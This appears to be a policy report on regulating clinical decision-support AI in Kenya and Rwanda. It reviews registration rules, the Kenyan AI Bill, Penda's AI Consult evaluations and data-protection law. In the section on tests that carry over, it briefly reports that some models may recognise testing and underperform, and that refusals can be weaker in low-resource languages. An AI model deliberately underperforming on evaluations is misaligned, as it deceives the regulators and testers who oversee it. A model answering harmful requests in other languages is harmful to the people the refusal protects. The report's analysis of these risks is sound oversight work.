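The Board sorts software into four categories by its medical use, the significance of the information it provides and the seriousness of the patient's condition. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, combines similar factors in a table that many countries use. In that table, software that informs a clinician about a minor illness is in category I, and software that diagnoses or treats a critical illness is in category IV. A tool for many conditions takes the category of the most serious one.

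If the Board works the same way, AI Consult would belong in category II or III. It checks every visit, so it will sometimes check a child with suspected meningitis. Under the forum's scheme, a tool used for a critical illness is in category II if it only informs the clinician and in category III if it drives the next decision. A green tick looks like information, but a red warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing is closer to driving the decision, even though the clinician may then leave the plan unchanged.

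#### Evidence

Applicants must describe the training data, the choice of model, the tests of its performance and how it fits into clinical work. They must also show that they meet international standards for areas such as risk management and information security. After registration, they must send the Board a performance report every year and report any harm to patients. The Board monitors tools more closely if they keep learning while in use.

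Penda could answer most of this. AI Consult had a "shadow mode" in which the model reviewed visits and stored its warnings without showing them to the clinician. A company could use such a mode to test a tool on Kenyan patients before it affected their care, then give the Board the results. Penda's records of each model call would also supply much of the yearly report.

Penda wrote instructions for GPT-4o and trained nothing itself, and OpenAI has not published a full account of the model's training data. Penda could document its instructions, examples and tests, and leave the training data blank. If the Board accepts that, its requirement to document training data will mean little for the tools that clinics are now most likely to buy. If the Board insists on the training data, a frontier developer would have to share its training records with a Kenyan regulator, or the Board would refuse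 its customers. A sensible compromise would be to ask for more local testing where the training data are unknown.

Five years is also a long time for a tool whose owner can easily switch models. A registration granted for AI Consult on GPT-4o would be a poor guide to how the tool would perform on a later model, which might give better advice on average but still make new mistakes.

#### Are the guidelines in force?

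Reports disagree about whether the guidelines are in force. The Standard describes them as already in force. On 16 April, Ouma (2026), in *Kenya tightens oversight of medical device software*, called them draft guidance. Six days later, The Star (2026) reported that the Board had published them the week before, and that makers must now prove their software is safe and accurate before it enters the Kenyan market. On 6 May, Ngugi (2026), in *Kenya Pushes Clinical-Level Oversight for AI Tools in Healthcare*, wrote that the Board was still drafting rules for health AI, which may mean these guidelines or a further set. The Star's account of the guidelines is probably the most reliable, since it came after Ouma's and its reporter spoke to the Board's lead on medical devices.

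The guidelines may matter less than the law behind them. Kenya Law's *The Pharmacy and Poisons (Registration of Health Products and Technologies) Rules* (2022) has been binding since June 2022. If clinic software counts as a health technology under those rules, the Board can require registration whatever the status of its newer guidelines. A chain like Penda, which built AI Consult for its own clinics and does not sell it, could also ask the Board whether the rules treat in-house tools differently. Device laws elsewhere sometimes treat them more leniently than products on the market.

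Kenya could also use another regulator's reviews. Under a five-year health agreement with the United States, it should rely on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise some medical products by December 2026, as Muchangi (2025) reported. The agreement also covers diagnostics and other health innovations. Relying on the FDA saves a small agency from repeating drug reviews, but it would help little with clinical decision support. US law exempts some of this software from FDA review when clinicians can check the basis of its advice themselves, and a tool built in Nairobi for Nairobi clinics would probably have no FDA review to rely on.

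### The AI Bill

Senator Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill, which had its first reading in the Senate on 2 April 2026, would add a regulator for all uses of AI. According to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026), the bill would create an AI Commissioner who could inspect systems, demand information, issue fines and keep a public register of high-risk systems. The Commissioner would classify systems as unacceptable, high, limited or minimal risk. Health care is one of the sectors whose systems would count as high risk.

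Anyone who provides or deploys a high-risk system would have to assess its risks and its effects on human rights before putting it into use, and act on the findings. They would also have to keep records of their data, make the system's decisions traceable, and disclose its purpose, its degree of automation and what they had done about bias. The Commissioner would review the assessments for public-sector systems. A private chain could keep its assessment in its own files until an audit or complaint, whereas the Board sees a maker's evidence before it registers a product.

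Deploying a high-risk system without an assessment could bring a fine of up to five million shillings (around $39,000), two years in prison, or both. Failing to disclose what the Bill requires could bring a fine of up to one million shillings or six months in prison. Directors who knew of a company's offence and did not take due care would also be guilty. These penalties would deter the directors of a Nairobi clinic chain far more than a company in San Francisco. It is unclear from the digest whether "providers" would include the maker of a general model that someone else had built into a clinic tool.

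For clinics, the Bill's institutions have two weaknesses. First, the proposed advisory committee would include the ICT ministry, the data protection office, NACOSTI and nominees of the county governors, but not the health ministry or the Pharmacy and Poisons Board. Second, the Commissioner's office could accept grants, gifts and donations. These could become important because the ICT ministry has told members of parliament that the 2026/27 budget has no specific money for AI development or regulation, according to Kahawatungu's *Kenya Plans AI Law in 2027 as MPs Raise Concerns Over Misinformation*. The ministry plans to seek resources from the Treasury and development partners. A foundation that pays for AI tools in Kenyan clinics could then also fund the Commissioner's office that regulates them.

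Kenya's AI Bill is not law and may never be. Ngugi (2026), in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, reported that the Senate's ICT committee advised against proceeding because it thought the penalties too harsh and the rules too heavy for a young industry, and feared that local developers would leave the market. Ngugi finds the worry reasonable, since most Kenyan AI firms are start-ups that adapt open-source tools and have little money for lawyers, but he points out that rejecting the Bill leaves the gap it was meant to fill. He also describes fines based on a share of turnover, which do not appear in Parliament's list of penalties. Such fines would partly answer the committee's objection because they would rise with a company's size.

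The Kenyan Senate committee, which reported on 7 October, wants a national AI policy to come before the AI Bill (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*). The Senate listed the Bill for second reading on 26 November but had published no outcome by 1 December. If the Senate votes in favour, the Bill would still need a committee of the whole House, a third reading and presidential assent, according to the tracker in Mzalendo's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026). The ICT ministry intends to send a draft policy to Cabinet by the end of December and to start work on its own Bill in January 2027.

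The courts may add pressure. On 6 February the High Court issued an order on an urgent petition arguing that the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI threatens privacy and equality, according to iAfrica's *Kenya's Senate Debates AI Bill That Would Criminalize Deepfakes*.

### One tool, two files

If the Bill or a similar law passes, a clinic chain with a tool like AI Consult would have to classify the tool twice and keep two sets of documents.

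| | Board's guidelines | AI Bill |
|---|---|---|
| What decides the class | Medical use, significance of the information, seriousness of the condition | Risk to health, safety, rights, the environment or society |
| Likely class for AI Consult | II or III of four, if the Board follows the forum's table | High, the second of four |
| Who judges it before use | The Board, from the maker's evidence | The provider and deployer; the Commissioner reviews public-sector assessments |
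| What the file contains | Training data, choice of model, performance tests, clinical workflow, technical standards | Risk and human rights assessments, steps against bias, disclosures, data records |
| Yearly report | Performance, to the Board | Compliance, to the Commissioner |

The Bill's risk classes do not match the Board's. The Bill would class any tool used in the health sector as high risk. That could include software that only books appointments, which the Board would probably not regard as a medical device. A program that helps a clinician with mild rashes might be in the Board's lowest category but still need a human rights assessment under the Bill. According to the Standard, a clinic that satisfies the Board should be well on its way to meeting the Bill's general requirements, but meeting the Bill's requirements would not be enough to satisfy the Board.

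Some of the extra paperwork would be useful. Suppose AI Consult gives good advice overall but often misunderstands clinicians' notes that are partly in Swahili. A performance report with a single accuracy figure could hide that, while an assessment of bias and rights should include a check for it. But reporting the same missed drug allergy to two offices, in two formats and on two dates, would not protect anyone further.

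The Standard objects that the Bill has no provision for unified reporting or cooperation between the Board and the Commissioner. Delegation could partly solve this. According to Parliament's digest, the Commissioner could delegate any power to a regulator that an Act of Parliament has established. The Board is such a regulator, so it could check medical software against both sets of requirements and accept one file. But the Commissioner would have to choose to give up the work, and the Board would need staff who can judge questions of rights as well as accuracy. A ministry writing a new Bill in 2027 could include the arrangement in the text.

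### Rwanda and Horizon 1000

Rwanda has an ethics committee, a medicines regulator and a data protection office with broadly similar roles. The approvals Horizon 1000 would need from each depend on which tools the partners install and whether anyone studies the results.

The Rwanda National Ethics Committee reviews research on people, so it may have nothing to approve while the tools are only part of ordinary care. It would have research to review if the partners compared patients in clinics with and without the tools in order to publish the findings. Counting how often nurses open the tools would probably be routine monitoring. OpenAI has promised to judge the programme by whether it improves care, which could lead to either research or routine monitoring.

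The Rwanda Food and Drugs Authority, set up by a 2018 law to regulate the quality, safety and efficacy of medical products, would oversee the tools themselves. It issued its *Guidelines for the Review and Approval of Software as Medical Devices (SaMD)* (2025) in December, a month before the partners announced Horizon 1000. The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper, reports that the programme's tools should improve diagnosis, the use of resources and decisions about the health system. Software that suggests a diagnosis has a medical purpose, so the authority would have to approve it. A program that forecasts how many malaria tests a district will need probably falls outside its remit. The partners also plan to bring tools into people's homes, where there may be no health worker to catch a mistake, so the authority would have good reason to examine those more closely.

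Rwanda's data protection office, part of the National Cyber Security Authority, enforces a 2021 law on personal data. Organisations that handle such data must register with the office, and the law limits storing the data abroad. Penda keeps its own records in Kenya, but Rwanda runs national systems for community health workers, clinics and hospitals that feed a National Health Intelligence Centre in Kigali. If Horizon 1000's tools draw on those systems, the health ministry would probably be responsible for much of the data, and the office, unlike its Kenyan counterpart in the Penda case, would have to supervise another part of its own government.

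Neither OpenAI's announcement nor the New Times' report mentions approval from any of these three bodies. The approvals may exist, or the partners may not yet have chosen the tools that would need them. Publishing reference numbers, as Korom and colleagues did for their ethics approval and research licence, would settle the question.

The health ministry could also test the tools itself. The intelligence centre has an AI lab, and validation and evaluation form one of its four areas of work, according to allAfrica's *Bill Gates Visits Rwanda's Health Intelligence Centre* (2026). The lab would be well suited to checking whether the tools follow Rwanda's clinical guidelines. The ministry says its work with the Gates Foundation will help the centre expand, mainly in predicting outbreaks. The lab would then be judging tools that one of its backers had paid for, so it is even more important that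 the Rwanda FDA makes its own decision.

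## Does a safety evaluation from one country hold in another?

The Rwanda FDA would save a lot of work if it could rely on tests already run in a developer's offices in California or in Penda's clinics in Nairobi. Some of the results would be just as sound in Kigali, others would mean little there, and a few could mislead. This depends mostly on whether the tests measured the model itself or the conditions in the place where it was tested.

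Orembo distinguishes model risk from deployment risk, which testers have to look for again in each new place. Her examples of deployment risk, none of which a test for weapons knowledge would catch, include a credit-scoring system that shuts out informal workers, an automated welfare system that offers no appeal, and a medical translation model untested in the patient's language.

Her claim that a model can pass every frontier evaluation and still produce unsafe results elsewhere is hard to dispute, because those evaluations do not test for such failures. She also argues that the harm is often greater where public institutions have fewer resources. Safety rules tend to rely on working courts, a data protection authority with real powers, reliable electricity and a press that reports failures. Where these are missing, a company's transparency report that could otherwise lead to an inquiry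 or a lawsuit may lead to nothing.

This is plausible, but she offers no measurements. A ministry choosing a clinic tool also needs to know how often the tool would be wrong in its own clinics.

### Why an accurate alarm can be mostly wrong

Suppose a tool warns clinicians that a patient may have a serious infection. Careful tests have shown that it has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, so it gives a warning for 90% of infected patients and no warning for 90% of the others. Two clinics each use it on 1,000 patients. In clinic A, 20% of patients have the infection, and in clinic B, only 2% do.

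| | Clinic A (20% ill) | Clinic B (2% ill) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the infection | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 180 | 18 |
| Missed patients | 20 | 2 |
| Patients without the infection | 800 | 980 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 180 of 260 (69%) | 18 of 116 (16%) |

The tool is equally accurate in both clinics, yet most of its alarms are right in clinic A and most are wrong in clinic B. The general formula, in which prevalence means the share of patients who have the condition, is:

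Share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Specificity in clinic B would have to rise from 90% to about 99.2% for 69% of its alarms to be correct. That would cut the false alarms from 98 to 8, but few tools could manage it without missing more patients. At 90% specificity, clinicians there will see more than five false alarms for every correct one, and they may well stop reading the alarms, including the 18 correct ones.

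Moving a tool from clinic B to clinic A is also risky. If its makers had tested it only in clinic B, they would have seen two missed patients in 1,000 and might have called it safe, but it would miss 20 in 1,000 in clinic A.

Sensitivity and specificity can also change. A tool that performs well on hospital patients, whose illness is usually advanced, may do worse in a clinic where people arrive on the first day of a fever. Such differences also occur within countries. Malaria is common around Lake Victoria in western Kenya and rare in Nairobi, so a fever tool that works in one area may need new thresholds in the other.

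### Three evaluations of AI Consult

Of the several evaluations of Penda's AI Consult, three bear most directly on whether the tool is safe and useful, and each had a different main outcome. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) audited the tool's advice. Korom and colleagues, the team from Penda and OpenAI, examined clinicians' decisions. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Medicine*, reported a randomised trial of whether patients did better with the tool. Ambrose Agweyu, who led both the audit and the trial, works at the KEMRI-Wellcome Trust Research Programme, a medical research institute in Kenya.

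| | Audit | Study with OpenAI | Trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of visits | July to September 2024 | 30 January to 18 April 2025 | 22 April to 16 July 2025 |
| Who ran it | KEMRI-Wellcome, PATH and Penda | Penda and OpenAI | KEMRI-Wellcome, University of Birmingham, PATH and Penda |
| Tool | First version, at the press of a button, on GPT-4o | Second version, automatic, on GPT-4o | Second version, automatic, on GPT-4o |
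| Clinics | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Clinicians compared | No comparison group | 57 with the tool, 49 without | 52 with the tool, 51 without |
| Visits | 1,469 | 39,579, of which physicians rated 5,666 | 9,347 |
| Main outcome | Quality and safety of the advice | Errors visible in the notes | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Who judged it | A panel of trained physicians | 108 physicians, 29 from Kenya | Six Kenyan family physicians |

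#### The advice

In the audit, the physicians judged that 99% of the tool's responses agreed with local guidelines, and 3.4% contained invented or clinically wrong material. But 115 responses, or 7.8%, included a potentially harmful recommendation, most often an unsuitable medicine. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, was 6.5% to 9.3%. The physicians rated 37 of these recommendations as major safety concerns and 78 as minor.

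Clinicians appear to have followed the harmful advice, wholly or partly, in 67 of the 115 cases. But the tool also reduced a risk in the clinician's own notes in 118 visits. There were safety concerns about those notes in 37% of visits before the tool gave any advice, so care already had safety problems. Follow-up reviews found no patient injured by the harmful advice.

These results look worse than those of Penda's own staff, who had reviewed 100 visits with an early form of the same version and found no unsafe advice in the 99 they could judge. If 7.8% of responses were harmful, the chance of finding none in 99 would be about 1 in 3,000, so luck probably doesn't explain the difference. But if Penda's staff would have counted only the major concerns as unsafe, which made up 2.5% of responses, the chance rises to about 8%. The two teams may have used different thresholds for unsafe advice,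 so a regulator who receives a safety figure from abroad should also ask for the grading instructions.

#### The clinicians' decisions

For the study with OpenAI, 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of visits during Penda's randomised rollout of the second version. They did not know which clinicians had the tool, and scored each visit from 1 to 5 in four areas. A score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. The main results cover visits from 1 March, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool.

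| Area | Fewer errors with the tool | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 31.8% | 21.9% to 40.5% |
| Choice of tests | 10.3% | 1.0% to 18.8% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 6.9% to 24.2% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 6.8% to 18.3% |

These are relative reductions. Korom and colleagues also report that the tool prevented one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. These figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. The tool helped, but the physicians still found a treatment error in about half the visits where clinicians had it.

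A green tick was also weak reassurance, because the physicians found treatment errors in 34% of the visits that ended green, compared with 68% of those that ended with a red treatment warning. These percentages depend on how common errors were at Penda, as with the alarms in the two imaginary clinics. In a clinic with fewer errors, a smaller share of the red warnings would be correct.

One reason for caution about the size of the effect is that two physicians rating the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than chance would produce. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The physicians did not know who had the tool, so their disagreement probably did more to obscure a difference between the groups than to create one.

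The second reason is that the physicians judged notes, and the tool prompted clinicians to write longer ones (about 600 characters against 490 by the end). Some of the improvement in history-taking may therefore be better record-keeping. Longer notes are a less likely explanation for the improvement in treatment, because a wrong medicine is an error however long the note is.

The effect also depended on how Penda managed its staff. Treatment errors fell 4.3% in the first month, with an interval from −3.0% to 11.1%, so the tool may have had no effect in that period. The larger reduction came after Penda had made the tool faster and more reliable and had begun the coaching and comparisons between colleagues. Another clinic chain with the same model and instructions could still get only the first month's result.

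Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, and the reviewers found none in which AI Consult's advice had caused harm. One report concerned an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen who died early in the rollout. The tool had produced several red warnings that recommended oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. But the software was not yet showing red warnings reliably, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. The advice was right, so this case would have counted as a success in a test of the model alone.

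Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit. Of those who answered, 3.8% in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. Chance could easily produce this difference. About 60% of patients did not answer, which also weakens the comparison.

#### The patients' health

To find out whether the tool helped patients, the trial's researchers randomly assigned clinical officers to work with or without it, and called patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and PATH, a global health charity in Seattle, sponsored it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice during the tool's development, but Agweyu and colleagues say OpenAI had no part in designing, analysing or reporting the trial. Two of the paper's authors hold stock options in Penda. Kenya's Pharmacy and Poisons Board had decided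 that the tool was outside its remit.

Treatment failure meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Pairs of Kenyan physicians judged each reported event without knowing whether the clinician had the tool. They counted 102 failures among the 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool (2.2%) and 94 among the 4,654 in the other group (2.0%).

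After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The raw failure rate was higher with the tool, probably because the two groups drew their patients from a different mix of clinics. For example, the Zimmerman clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the group with the tool and 401 to the other, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics recover more slowly whatever the clinician does, the raw percentages partly reflect differences between neighbourhoods.

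The adjusted figure is the better guide, but its interval includes no effect and a small harm. News coverage made the result sound stronger. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a story from the American broadcaster NPR, described a 23% decrease in treatment failures. It said the decrease was not statistically significant, but a reader would be unlikely to guess that the group with the tool had slightly more failures in the raw count.

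The trial was also too small to be conclusive. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, a very large effect for a program that comments on notes. Bilal Mateen, a senior author and PATH's chief AI officer, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. He is also working to bring the tool to health systems around the world, so he had reason to hope for a better result than the one he published.

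The physicians attributed none of the 33 serious events (27 hospital admissions and 6 deaths) to the tool, but this does not rule out rare harm. If the tool seriously harmed one patient in every 1,600, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no such case among 4,693 patients. Over the 400,000 visits Penda handles in a year, that rate would mean 250 seriously harmed patients. The researchers warn against reading the result as proof that care with the tool is equally safe.

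Physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and gave better ratings to the diagnoses (odds ratio 1.74, 1.28 to 2.36) and treatment plans (odds ratio 1.71, 1.25 to 2.34) of clinicians who had the tool. They also examined 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red warnings and rated 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

#### Why the outcome changes the verdict

Taken alone, the study with OpenAI suggests that AI Consult works and the trial's main result suggests that it does not, but the two are more compatible than they seem. Physicians found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without the tool in early 2025, yet a few months later only about 2% of patients in nearly the same clinics had a treatment failure. Most errors in primary care evidently do not make a patient noticeably worse within two weeks. Alastair Denniston, a co-author of the trial, explains in the University of Birmingham's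 *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many patients have conditions that clear up on their own, so even much better reasoning may change few outcomes.

Some benefits would also come too late for the trial to record. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but a yellow warning prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Without the warning she would have sent him home, and if the cold had cleared up, he could easily have counted as a success on day 14.

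The errors that physicians count in notes are also an imperfect measure of health, because some, such as prescribing an unnecessary but harmless vitamin, may never have mattered. Patients' own reports can mislead too. In the study with OpenAI, patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9% against 12.3%), presumably because they had received the medicine they wanted. A tool that stopped needless antibiotics could therefore do worse on that measure while giving better care.

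The trial also tested the tool without added incentives to use it, whereas the gains in the earlier study came while Penda was coaching its staff. It began in the same clinic chain four days after the earlier rollout ended, so unless Penda kept the same groups, some officers in the trial's comparison group had recently used the tool for weeks. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes before any warning appeared, so the comparison group may have performed better than usual, which would make the tool look less useful.

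The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) states that studies in Kenya "demonstrated improved outcomes" from clinical AI support. If this refers to the Penda studies, they have so far shown improvements in clinicians' decisions but not in patients' health. A ministry that reads only the summary could easily expect patients' health to improve.

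### Language and local practice

Penda's results come from a private chain of city clinics that has used electronic records since 2017. After Penda introduced an earlier decision tool without AI, along with other quality measures, its adherence to guidelines rose from the national level of about 40% to over 90%. Agweyu and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to rural or public clinics, and suggest that the AI tool might help more where care is worse.

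The tool might also help less because it can only check what a clinician types, and a nurse who has a long queue and keeps a paper register won't type anything. Even at Penda, the auditors rated 23% of the initial notes as totally inadequate or in need of significant improvement.

The trial's patients also differ from rural patients. Clinicians prescribed malaria medicine to only 59 of the 9,347 patients, so the trial offers almost no evidence on malaria care. Malaria care is a large part of a clinic's work in much of Rwanda, where Horizon 1000 is to begin.

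Several of the model's mistakes at Penda came from missing local context. In the audit, Agweyu and colleagues describe a response that interpreted "FGC" as female genital circumcision, when the clinician meant "fair general condition". Another flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although it is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. Once someone noticed these mistakes, a developer could correct both with a few lines of instructions. But a correction for Nairobi's altitude could be wrong in Mombasa, at sea level, where the same reading in a child with a cough might deserve more attention.

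Although the auditors found that 99% of the first version's responses followed local guidelines, several clinicians who used the second version asked for closer alignment with Kenyan guidelines. One named meningitis, heart attack and hypertensive emergency as problem areas. Mistakes with these conditions are the most likely to be fatal, but the conditions are rare in primary care, so a tool could handle them badly and still score 99% overall.

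#### Languages with little training data

Language is a harder problem than altitude, because a few lines of instructions cannot teach a model a language. The United Nations panel reports that current models produce unsafe output more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English. The panel estimates that over 1,000 of the world's more than 7,000 languages now have the social, digital and data foundations for meaningful inclusion in AI systems, but developers build and test models in only a small fraction of them. Orembo says the panel's examples of mistranslation include confused categories of disease and antibiotics translated as insecticides.

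A fluent machine translation can hide this kind of error. A mother told in good Kinyarwanda to give her child an insecticide may suspect a mistake, but she has no reason to suspect one if the translation has "twice a day" where the clinician wrote "once a day".

Translation also adds steps at which a tool can fail. Suppose a Rwandan nurse writes notes in Kinyarwanda, software translates them into English, the model gives advice, and software translates the advice back. If each translation preserves the clinical meaning 95% of the time and the advice is right 90% of the time, the nurse receives correct advice in about 81% of cases (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95), assuming the errors are independent. The developer could honestly report 90% accuracy from its English test, but that figure would overstate how often the nurse receives correct advice.

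The UN panel gives an encouraging example from Rwanda, where health workers responded well to a tool that translates to and from Kinyarwanda. Their response is evidence that they are willing to use the tool, but weaker evidence that it is accurate, because translation errors they could not see would not have lowered their opinion of it. The Kenyan studies tested support in English, so they don't show whether the translation is accurate either.

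#### Local benchmarks

A local benchmark can find some of these problems before a tool reaches a patient. Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) built one from 5,107 clinical scenarios written in Kenya, described in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*. They gave a random 507 to Kenyan clinicians and to five models: OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and MedGemma, and DeepSeek-R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The questions were open-ended, like those clinicians ask, and physicians scored the answers for accuracy, safety, communication and suitability to the context without knowing their source.

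This test is much closer to the work of a Kenyan clinic than an American multiple-choice exam is. It also compares models with the clinicians who would otherwise make the decision, which is fairer than comparing them with perfection. But a written scenario contains the facts a clinician needs, while a real note may leave some out, such as a child's weight. Agweyu and colleagues point out that experts disagree on whether such tests guarantee anything about performance with real patients. A benchmark is therefore more useful for ruling a model out than for approving one. If a model responds to a tidy scenario by recommending a drug that Kenya does not stock, it will probably do the same in a busy clinic.

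Local design can make a large difference to the scores. The UN panel cites an AI assistant in a national health app that correctly judged how urgently patients needed care in 93% of first-line triage cases, compared with 85% for a comparable foreign product. This is a single comparison, and a ministry would still need to know whether the remaining errors sent sick people home or healthy people to hospital.

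Patients also need access to treatment to benefit from a correct result. AI has helped to screen over 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness. The panel attributes the benefit partly to an existing network that made sure patients received treatment. In a district without an eye surgeon, the same software could read the same photographs equally well without improving anyone's sight.

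Trial results may not transfer to rich countries either. Richard Riley, another of the trial's authors, says researchers still need to evaluate whether its findings apply in higher-income settings, where standards of care are already high. A British regulator would have no more reason to accept Penda's results without further tests than a Kenyan regulator would with results from Birmingham.

### Tests that do carry over

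Developers have a good case for running some tests only once. Testers checking whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon want to know the most it can do, so they can use the language in which it performs best and employ experts to draw out its knowledge. If they do this well, the result is an upper limit for every country, because a user in Nairobi will not get more out of the same model than they did. Repeating the test in each of Africa's 54 countries would take scarce specialists away from other work and put dangerous material into more hands.

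The same reasoning applies to hacking. On CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can reproduce known security flaws across 1,507 tasks, the UN panel reports a score of 83.1% for preview versions of 2026 models, up from 22.6% a year earlier. Hospitals in Kigali and Boston run much of the same software, so the result is equally relevant to both. Weapons and cyberattacks also cross borders, so people in Rwanda benefit from a careful test in California even if the testers never considered Rwanda.

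Safeguards are different, because testing them means finding the model's weakest point. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in a language with less training data. The panel adds that safeguards may not suit local forms of misuse, such as an East African scam that uses mobile money platforms and local languages. Developers who want to claim that their refusals work in Kenya should therefore test them in Swahili, preferably with Kenyans who know how the scams work.

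Even the tests that carry over to another country have serious weaknesses, though these are no worse in Rwanda than in the United States. According to the panel, companies largely design the safety evaluations of their own models, government experts mostly see the data that companies choose to share, and some models may recognise that they are being tested and underperform.

Developers can also argue that their customers are better placed to test for deployment risk, and Penda's experience supports this. Korom and colleagues found that they could adapt a general model to Kenya by describing the local diseases, guidelines and clinic in its instructions, without further training. Penda's staff knew which tests their laboratories could run, and a team in San Francisco could not have found that out for every clinic that uses its models.

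But Penda is an unusual customer, with its own technical team and years of data. A fair division of labour would have developers do more than they do now for small clinics and district hospitals. Even without knowing anything about a clinic, they could at least publish error rates by language for medical questions and warn customers before a new version replaces the one those customers have tested.

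### What a second country would have to repeat

The table sets out how far a host regulator could rely on results from abroad for a clinical decision support tool.

| What the testers measured | Repeat in the new country? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of weapons or hacking | Rarely | The ability belongs to the model |
| Refusal of dangerous requests | Yes, in local languages | Safeguards can be weaker in some languages |
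| Agreement with clinical guidelines | Yes | Each health ministry writes its own |
| Share of warnings that are right | Yes | It depends on how common the illness or error is |
| Clinicians' response to the advice | Yes | It depends on training, workload and management |
| Patients' health | Where affordable | It depends on the whole health system |

When a model is evaluated in another country, a failure is usually more informative than a success. If a model misreads abbreviations in Nairobi, a regulator in Kigali has good reason to suspect that it will misread local ones too, but the regulator would learn little about how it handles Kinyarwanda shorthand if it read the Nairobi abbreviations correctly.

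The last row is the most important and the least practical. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients in 12 weeks. At that rate, a trial of 139,000 would take more than three years, which is longer than EVAH's 24-month limit and probably longer than the life of the model. Agweyu and colleagues call their results a benchmark for one moment, since newer models will probably reason better. They list the model as the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but the trial began in April, and OpenAI's first GPT-4o release dates from May 2024, so the year may be an error. A regulator would want to know which version was tested, because the results apply to that version.

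The audit would be much easier to copy. Agweyu's physicians needed 1,469 records to estimate the rate of harmful advice to within about 1.5 percentage points. The Rwanda FDA could ask Horizon 1000's partners to run a tool in shadow mode in a few clinics, with its advice hidden from clinicians so that it posed no risk to patients, and have Rwandan physicians grade a similar number of visits. The grading would cost far less than a trial, and the partners could repeat it whenever the developer changed the model. Nicholas Okumu, a surgeon and health AI researcher at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi who took no part in the trial, told NPR that even approved AI can cause harm, "so oversight has to stay active".

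## Who controls the data once it reaches a foreign developer?

Running a tool in shadow mode keeps untested advice away from patients but does not protect the privacy of their notes. If the tool depends on a foreign model, each note still goes to the developer's computers, whether or not the clinician sees the reply. The clinic's control over the note then depends mostly on its contract with the developer, yet the clinic may be held responsible in its own country for what happens on the developer's servers.

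### Before the note leaves

Data protection laws distinguish a *data controller*, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a *data processor*, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. Under OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, OpenAI is the processor. Penda is presumably the controller in its own deployment. In a national programme, the controller could be the health ministry. Patients would need to know who the controller is, because complaints and deletion requests go to the controller first. If a patient writes to OpenAI directly, the company forwards the request to its customer and does not reply without the customer's permission.

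Kenya and Rwanda both treat health data as sensitive and restrict its export, but their rules differ.

| | Kenya (Data Protection Act 2019 and 2021 regulations) | Rwanda (personal data law of 2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis for using health data | A health care provider or someone bound to secrecy must handle it or be responsible for it | Consent, or another listed ground such as medical care |
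| Sending it abroad | The patient's consent, plus confirmation of appropriate safeguards | Authorisation from the data protection office, the patient's consent, or another listed ground |
| Storage | For primary and secondary care, process it in Kenya or keep at least one working copy there | In Rwanda, unless the office has issued a certificate that allows storage abroad |
| Deletion | Patients can demand it when the holder no longer has a right to the data | Patients can demand it on listed grounds |

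Kenya's consent rule is the harder one for a clinic tool to meet. Penda's ethics committee accepted the chain's general consent form for research, but it was not ruling on whether the form covers sending notes to a company in another country. If the tool ran during visits by patients who had not agreed to the form, and the notes could identify them, Penda would need another basis for the transfer, and the Act offers few for sensitive data.

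The simplest precaution is to remove names, phone numbers and record numbers before sending data. Checking a child's dose does not require the child's name. A free-text note can still identify someone, for instance by mentioning that the patient is a village's only midwife.

OpenAI leaves all of this to the customer, who must promise to have given every notice and obtained every consent the law requires. The addendum also states that "no sensitive data is intended to be transferred" unless a user includes it unexpectedly. Requests from a clinic tool consist of sensitive data, so a Kenyan regulator could fairly question whether the contract was written with patients in mind.

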